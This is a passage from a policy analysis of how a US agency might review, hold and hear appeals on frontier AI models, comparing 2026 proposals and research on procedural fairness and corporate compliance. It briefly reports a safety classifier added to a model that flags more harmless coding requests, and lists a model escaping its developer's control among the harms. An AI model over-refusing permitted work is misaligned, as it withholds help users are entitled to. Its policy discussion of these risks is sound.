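No developer appeals an approval, so ordinary appeals can only make a regime more permissive. Reviewers may also learn to avoid holds, since these are the only decisions anyone will challenge.

Giving outsiders a right to challenge approvals would help. Someone other than a patent's owner can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel the patent, and the challenger is often a company that the owner has sued. An AI developer's rivals have the money and knowledge to find a model's weaknesses, but they also profit from delaying it. An agency could accept evidence from anyone who discloses their commercial interests. It could leave the model on sale while it checks the evidence, unless the evidence points to severe harm. Amazon's report about Fable 5 was in effect such a challenge, but it went to a cabinet secretary and followed no published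 procedure.

The EU already has something similar. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to systemic risks.

Outsiders can only report the mistakes they notice, however. Random duplicate reviews can catch some of the others, but if the agency duplicates four of its 20 reviews in a year, any one mistaken approval has only a one-in-five chance of a second look. The agency should commit in advance to reopening an approval if the second team finds something serious, so that the duplicate reviews are used to correct its leniency as well as measure it.

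### Current proposals

Several proposals would replace the improvised process of June 2026 with one that has written findings and time limits. They differ most in whom the government must persuade before it can stop a model.

| | Atlantic Council | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | Broad, ongoing harm | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm |
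| Who must be convinced before a hold | CAISI, which would write the finding | The commerce secretary | A federal court |
| How the developer responds | An appeal under published criteria | A hearing in the Commerce Department, then court | In the same court case |

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to receive the written finding within 48 hours, and wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Expiry is a good safeguard because officials have to act to extend a hold. But requiring new evidence could force them to allow the release of a model that is as dangerous as it was a month earlier. Requiring a new finding based on current facts would be enough.

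*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, takes that approach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a 90-day final order, renewable on a new finding. Before a provisional order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one of several specified ways.

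The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 more to decide. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. That is much more than Anthropic got in June. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary picks, would run the hearing, so it wouldn't be independent.

Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on certain constitutional claims. Those claims have to concern the law itself or the secretary's authority, so the exception as written may not cover a complaint that a particular order was retaliation. A hold as long as the one on Fable 5 could begin and end before the hearing decision was due, without an ordinary claim reaching a judge. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and the order would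 stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

The bill has two other useful features. It would be the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls for that purpose, though they might try by citing a different reason. It would also allow lenient findings to be revisited. The government could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and the licensed private evaluators who assess the largest developers would have to report within seven days if they concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

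Anthropic's leaked draft protects developers much more. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to be on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Critics object that the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

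Requiring a court's approval first would make retaliation much harder, but the public would bear any harm caused by the delay. That harm could be severe if a developer were about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the power that officials used against it, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

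A compromise would let officials impose a short hold on their own authority, but the hold would lapse after about ten days unless they persuaded an independent panel or court to keep it in place. This would protect the public in an emergency without making the developer start the appeal. The Center for American Progress wants court review and disclosure to apply whatever legal authority officials use, and suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Court review under every authority would close an important gap, but a congressional override could bring back the favoritism that an independent appeal is meant to prevent, since companies with more allies in Congress would be more likely to win an override.

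## Whether perceived arbitrariness reduces compliance

American frontier model review depends heavily on developers' cooperation. If developers who think the regime is arbitrary cooperate less, inconsistent holds will harm the public as well as the companies that receive them. Research on other regulated businesses gives some support to the idea that perceived arbitrariness reduces cooperation, but the effects are smaller and less certain than advocates of fair procedure often assume. In 2026 the leading developers became more cooperative after the government's harshest decision, possibly out of fear.

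### Three predictions

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how officials make a decision, as distinct from whether the result is favorable. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people in a dispute want some control over the decision or over the process, for example by presenting their side. The psychologist Tom Tyler later applied similar ideas to everyday obedience. In Tyler's account, people who think officials treat them fairly come to see those officials as legitimate, and so accept unwelcome decisions and follow the rules when nobody is watching. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote Tyler's premise that such people obey "regardless of potential for punishment".

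Treating different businesses alike is one of the usual criteria for a fair procedure. If Tyler is right, a developer whose model gets a hold while a rival's similar model doesn't will become less cooperative, even on matters unrelated to the hold.

The deterrence account also predicts that arbitrary treatment reduces compliance, but for a different reason. Companies comply if the penalty they expect for breaking a rule outweighs the cost of following it. If safe and dangerous models are equally likely to be put on hold, making a model safer doesn't help its developer avoid a hold.

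However, an uncertain rule can also make companies do more than it requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each effect wins. Let F(x) be the chance of a penalty for a company whose conduct carries risk x. If the penalty is a fixed amount K, reducing the risk slightly saves the company

K × F′(x)

per unit of risk, where F′(x) is how steeply the chance of a penalty rises with risk. With a little uncertainty, the chance rises steeply near the threshold, so it is worth paying for a safety margin. With a lot of uncertainty, it rises so gently that extra safety work hardly helps.

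Suppose a hold costs a developer $100 million and each step of safety work costs $12 million. The developer can do up to three steps more than the threshold requires, or skip up to two. The table shows the developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, compared with just meeting the threshold and getting no hold. Reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, with the standard deviation given in steps.

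| Safety work | No errors | Errors of one step | Errors of four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps fewer | 76 | 74 | 45 |
| One step fewer | 88 | 72 | 48 |
| Exactly what the threshold requires | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| One step more | 12 | 28 | 52 |
| Two steps more | 24 | 26 | 55 |
| Three steps more | 36 | 36 | 59 |

If reviewers make no errors, the developer does exactly what the threshold requires. If they make small errors, it does two extra steps, and if they make large errors, it skips two. Slightly noisy review may therefore lead to safer models than the threshold requires, along with some needless work and delay, while very noisy review leads to more dangerous ones.

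Calfee and Craswell also show that companies over-comply only if the penalty jumps at the threshold. If a slight violation carries almost no penalty, uncertainty can only make a company under-comply. A forced withdrawal is a very large jump, so developers close to the threshold have a strong reason to be overcautious.

Large companies may respond mainly by asking for clearer rules. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov point out that uncertainty makes a penalty more likely, and that a company can't recover much of its loss by slightly adjusting its conduct. They are therefore not surprised that big corporations lobby for clarity and will accept less favorable rules to get it.

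### Evidence from regulated businesses

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports the first quantitative test of procedural justice on organizations rather than individuals. The study followed Australian nursing homes through two inspections, usually 18 to 20 months apart. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards, from health care to privacy. Makkai and Braithwaite then surveyed directors who had been in charge throughout, and tested whether homes improved more when their directors thought the process was fair.

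The study found no clear effect of perceived fairness on compliance. For each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale, a home met 0.15 more standards at the second inspection, with a standard error of 0.20. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 fewer standards to 0.54 more, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Fear of penalties didn't predict improvement either. Homes improved more if their inspectors reported using a lot of praise.

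Makkai and Braithwaite tested each aspect of fairness separately and found that only control predicted improvement. Homes improved more if their directors thought inspectors had listened to them and that their comments had influenced the ratings. The researchers had expected control to matter most, which makes a chance result less likely. But they asked about fairness after the second inspection, and directors whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

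Perceived fairness correlated much more strongly with directors' opinions of the inspection program (0.54) than with their homes' scores at the two inspections (0.01 and 0.15). Makkai and Braithwaite also describe a study of American companies in court-ordered arbitration, where those that considered the process fair were more likely to accept the result than to go to trial. Fairness may therefore influence whether a company fights a decision more than how well it follows the rules.

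When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, the reliability of their scores was at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Yet about a third of the directors disagreed that inspection teams were consistent. An agency that reduces its system noise may still look arbitrary unless it shows companies the results of its duplicate reviews.

But the nursing home directors agreed with an average of 28.5 of their 31 ratings, so few of them had much to resent. The study can't show how companies behave when they think a regime is seriously unfair.

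Other research on the same industry fits neither theory neatly. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* and found some evidence that homes complied better if their executives expected inspectors to detect violations. The likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. In another study, they found that homes improved after inspections in which managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

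Winter and May (2001) found in *Motiver til efterlevelse af miljøregulering* that Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules depended heavily on whether they knew the rules. A sense of duty and other people's opinions mattered as much as calculation. Formal inspections helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire. These results suggest that a secret framework will get less compliance even from companies that want to follow it, though they don't support relaxed regulation.

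In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis used surveys about taxation, social security and policing, and found that fair treatment influenced compliance more among people who doubted the legitimacy of the law itself. If that applies to companies, fair procedure matters more when the government's legal authority is in dispute, as it was with the export controls on Fable 5.

Investment studies measure what companies do rather than what they say. Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) asked whether companies responded less to these requirements in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a different electricity law. According to an earlier presentation of the work, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), average new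 capacity after the requirement rose from 28 to 204 megawatts a year in states without a repeal, but only from 45 to 108 in states with one.

Only eight states had repealed the earlier law, so other differences between states could explain part of the gap. But the details support Fabrizio's explanation. Earlier repeals reduced investment aimed at meeting a state's own requirement, but not investment that could serve demand elsewhere in the region. AI developers might similarly keep paying for security they need anyway, but hesitate to build a special test environment for an American framework that could change next year.

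Published rules also seem to reduce delay. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the FDA took about 7.2 months (34 percent) longer to approve the first medical device of its kind than later ones, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Technical novelty explained little of the difference, but approval times fell once the agency published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be first with a new kind of device. An unclear process may therefore deter small AI developers before it affects OpenAI or Google.

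### Whether fairness causes compliance

Nagin and Telep object that much of the research on procedural justice shows only correlation. People who say the police treat them fairly also tend to call the police legitimate and to obey the law. But that doesn't show that treating people more fairly would make them more law-abiding, because someone brought up to respect authority may give favorable answers to all three questions.

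Tyler interpreted an earlier version of this critique as a demand for randomized trials. Nagin and Telep reply that their objection is more basic. They argue that people's views of the law come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, so a few encounters with officials are unlikely to change them much. But they accept that newer research offers encouraging evidence that training can change police officers' attitudes, and that community policing can improve public opinion of the police.

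Tyler's reply relies partly on experiments from outside policing, but others have since looked for causal evidence within policing. In a doctoral thesis, Posch combined a police trial with several online experiments and concluded that procedural justice was central to legitimacy. Online experiments can establish what causes a stated attitude, but they are weaker evidence of what people do when compliance is burdensome.

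*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports the police trial, an attempt in Scotland to repeat a successful Australian experiment. During routine traffic stops, officers in the test group gave drivers spoken and written messages based on procedural justice. These drivers rated their encounters less favorably than drivers in the comparison group did.

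*Prying open the black box of causality*, a later analysis of the same data, found a fairly uniform effect, so one bad police unit probably wasn't to blame. In a presentation called *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, MacQueen and Bradford suggest that opinion of the police was already high and hard to improve. They also encountered problems with police culture and with how officers felt their own organization treated them. A regulator that hands its staff a script about fairness could have the same problems, especially if staff think their superiors have already decided.

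The trial doesn't refute the whole theory. Its messages failed to make drivers feel fairly treated, so it couldn't test what happens when drivers do feel that way. It also measured drivers' opinions at the roadside rather than how they drove later. No trial has yet shown that a fairer procedure makes large companies comply more.

### What carries over to AI companies

Nagin and Telep's doubts apply less to AI developers than to drivers. CAISI signed its first testing agreements in 2024, so a single hold can be much of a company's experience with the regulator. Nagin and Telep also argue that laws against violence and theft have lasting moral support, however the police behave. A 30-day review lacks that support, so developers' willingness to accept it may depend more on how officials run it.

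Developers also watch one another closely. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes a survey of 233 companies in eight industries. In each industry, another company had recently received a serious environmental penalty, but most respondents hadn't closely followed or remembered news of such penalties. By contrast, every leading AI developer knows what happened to Fable 5, so an arbitrary hold on one company can influence others that never received one.

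On the other hand, perceived unfairness may matter less when so much money is involved. A nursing home director can act on resentment or goodwill, but a large developer has lawyers, investors and competitors to consider. O'Brien reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring public share offerings in June. A company considering an offering has good reason to avoid another public fight with the government, whatever its executives think of the process.

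### How developers responded in 2026

A developer that considers the regime arbitrary could submit fewer models. In August, Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House hadn't briefed might not opt in, because they knew too little about the framework. This was a prediction, and it was more about lack of information than resentment. The companies with the most experience of review have cooperated. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its models after the Fable 5 hold, and Google described its early access for Gemini 4 as voluntary. No leading developer is publicly known to have refused a review.

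A company could also delay a release or keep a model for its own staff. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, said in June that the government's actions had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Any such moratorium had ended by September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models. A long-term drop in submissions would be hard to spot because outsiders don't know which models companies have decided not to release.

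Disclosing less information would be more dangerous and even harder to detect. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger enforcement, and recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer. Anthropic worked with officials on Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still lost the model three days after launch. But companies didn't stop disclosing. OpenAI reported two more security breaches within hours of the August White House meeting. Those reports don't show what else companies knew, or whether they would have disclosed more under a regime they trusted.

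There is better evidence that companies asked fewer questions. PYMNTS reports that industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. A policy adviser who works with major developers described them as "walking on eggshells". A company that is afraid to ask what a rule means may break it by mistake.

The clearest response was to comply while trying to change the rules. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 as officials had asked, but said in the same announcement that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic obeyed the export control order without challenging it in court, though it was already suing over the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

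The developers don't all want the same new rules. 高 reports that OpenAI favors a single national standard in place of state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory testing but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models. Some of this lobbying probably would have happened under a fairer regime too. But a trade group representing several leading AI companies also called for a formal process, as Baker and Raskolnikov would expect, and asking for clearer or even stricter rules isn't resisting regulation.

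A developer can comply formally without cooperating. *Regulating Aged Care*, a comparison of nursing home regulation in three countries, concludes that gaming the rules and going through the motions were bigger problems than open defiance. An AI developer could meet every deadline but never mention that the testers' harness was limiting its model's performance. On September 30, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Because the arrangement is self-regulatory, signing it is weak evidence of how much they will help government testers.

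There is hardly any sign of companies moving release or testing abroad. An American developer would still be subject to export controls if it did, and moving its staff and data centers would be slow and expensive. Washington has also asked to test new models before Britain's institute does, which gives companies less freedom to choose a foreign tester. Customers can move more easily than developers. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a supplier Washington can't shut off, even if Anthropic continues to cooperate fully.

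A developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights, because open-weight models are exempt. No company is known to have published weights for that reason, but an arbitrary regime makes doing so more tempting.

### Fear or legitimacy

Anthropic's greater cooperation after June doesn't show that it came to see the regime as legitimate. It made its promises while the government was blocking its best models, and Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Tyler's theory is about people who cooperate even without a threat, but Anthropic faced a serious threat. Its public statements are also weak evidence of how it saw the regime. O'Brien quotes the company as "pleased" that the government had partly lifted an order that the company had described as based on a misunderstanding.

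Calling the review scheme voluntary doesn't remove the threat. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

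Developers may have reasons to comply other than fear. Anthropic already supported government power to block dangerous models, so it may have been willing to give officials more access anyway. Developers may also want approval as a selling point, or may be worried about what their models can do. Google's limited release of Gemini 4 and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra could be over-compliance or sensible caution. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 is more suggestive of over-compliance, because it flags more harmless coding requests than before in order to stop a technique that Anthropic itself considered routine.

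These explanations predict different behavior in some situations:

| What to look at | If companies cooperate out of fear | If they see the regime as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| A court rules that export controls don't cover online use of a model | Cooperation falls soon afterward | Cooperation continues |
| Information that officials can't check or demand | Companies give the minimum | Companies volunteer it |
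| Questions and objections during a review | Rare, because complaining seems risky | Common, and companies accept the answers |
| Anonymous answers from staff | Much harsher than the company's public statements | Similar to them |
| Companies that have recently won an appeal | They remain as guarded as before | They become more open |

A court ruling would be the most informative test, because it would weaken the threat without changing how reviewers behave. But a company that already favored regulation might keep cooperating with a regime it considered unfair, so the best comparison would be between Anthropic and a company less sympathetic to government testing.

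Fear works best on behavior that officials can observe, such as submitting a model on time. But capability review depends on help that officials can't easily observe or demand, including advice on harnesses and early warnings about unexpected abilities. A developer that fears the regulator has reason to withhold any of this information that could lead to a hold.

### Inexpensive improvements

The evidence is strongest for letting companies respond before a decision and for making sure they know the rules. Australian nursing home inspectors routinely discussed their initial ratings with the home's staff, sometimes went back for more information, and sent a final report within ten days. The home then had six weeks to object. An AI agency could hold a similar meeting, perhaps for half a day, before it finalizes a model's scores. The developer could point out a faulty harness or an outdated version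 of the model, and the agency should record what it changed as a result, or why it changed nothing.

If the agency imposes a hold, it should tell the developer what would end it. A New Jersey inspector told Makkai and Braithwaite that nursing homes seldom appealed a ban on new admissions because they could get it lifted by fixing the problem. Telling the developer takes the agency little effort, and the sense of control it gives may prevent some appeals.

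Advance notice is also inexpensive. If the agency plans to change its threshold or a test requirement, it could give every developer the same notice, including small ones that may not have a covered model until next year. When two companies ask why their models were treated differently, the agency should give them consistent explanations in the same terms. One person could check each explanation against the last few before the agency sends it.

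Inspectors' praise had the clearest effect in the nursing home study, though that was also a correlation. Reviewers could tell a developer which safeguards worked well and describe the problems in the same report. They should avoid stock compliments, given the Scottish experience with prepared messages.

These measures are worth having even if they don't improve compliance. Nagin and Telep argue that fair treatment has social value of its own. *The limits of procedural justice* adds that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. A courteous meeting doesn't make an unjustified hold acceptable, and an agency shouldn't use the meeting to talk a company out of an appeal.

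### Monitoring cooperation

With only five or six leading developers, an agency can't rely on the kind of statistical analysis that Makkai and Braithwaite used. It can follow each company over time and compare its behavior before and after a hold. Useful measures include:

- how many days before a planned release the company submits its model
- whether it supplies a version without safeguards
- how long it takes to report a security incident after discovering it
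- how many serious problems the agency first hears about from someone else
- how many questions the company asks about the rules

None of these measures is reliable alone. For example, a company may ask fewer questions because the rules have become clearer, and a rise in reported incidents may mean more openness or worse security. A rise in reports from outsiders while the company's own reports fall is a stronger sign that it has become less open.

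The agency should also commission a confidential survey twice a year from an outside body. Company staff who work on reviews would say whether officials listened to them, whether they understood the reasons for the decision, and whether they would volunteer bad news. With so few companies, officials could guess who had said what, so the outside body should keep individual answers confidential and publish only combined results. It should ask some questions before each decision, to avoid the timing problem in the nursing home study.

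A randomized trial would give better evidence of cause and effect but would be hard to run. If the agency offered the new meeting in ten of its 20 reviews a year, chosen at random, the effect would have to be very large, about 1.25 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The agency would also be choosing by lot which companies get a meeting, in a regime they may already consider arbitrary. Offering the meeting to everyone and watching for changes would give weaker evidence but would be a fairer way to start.
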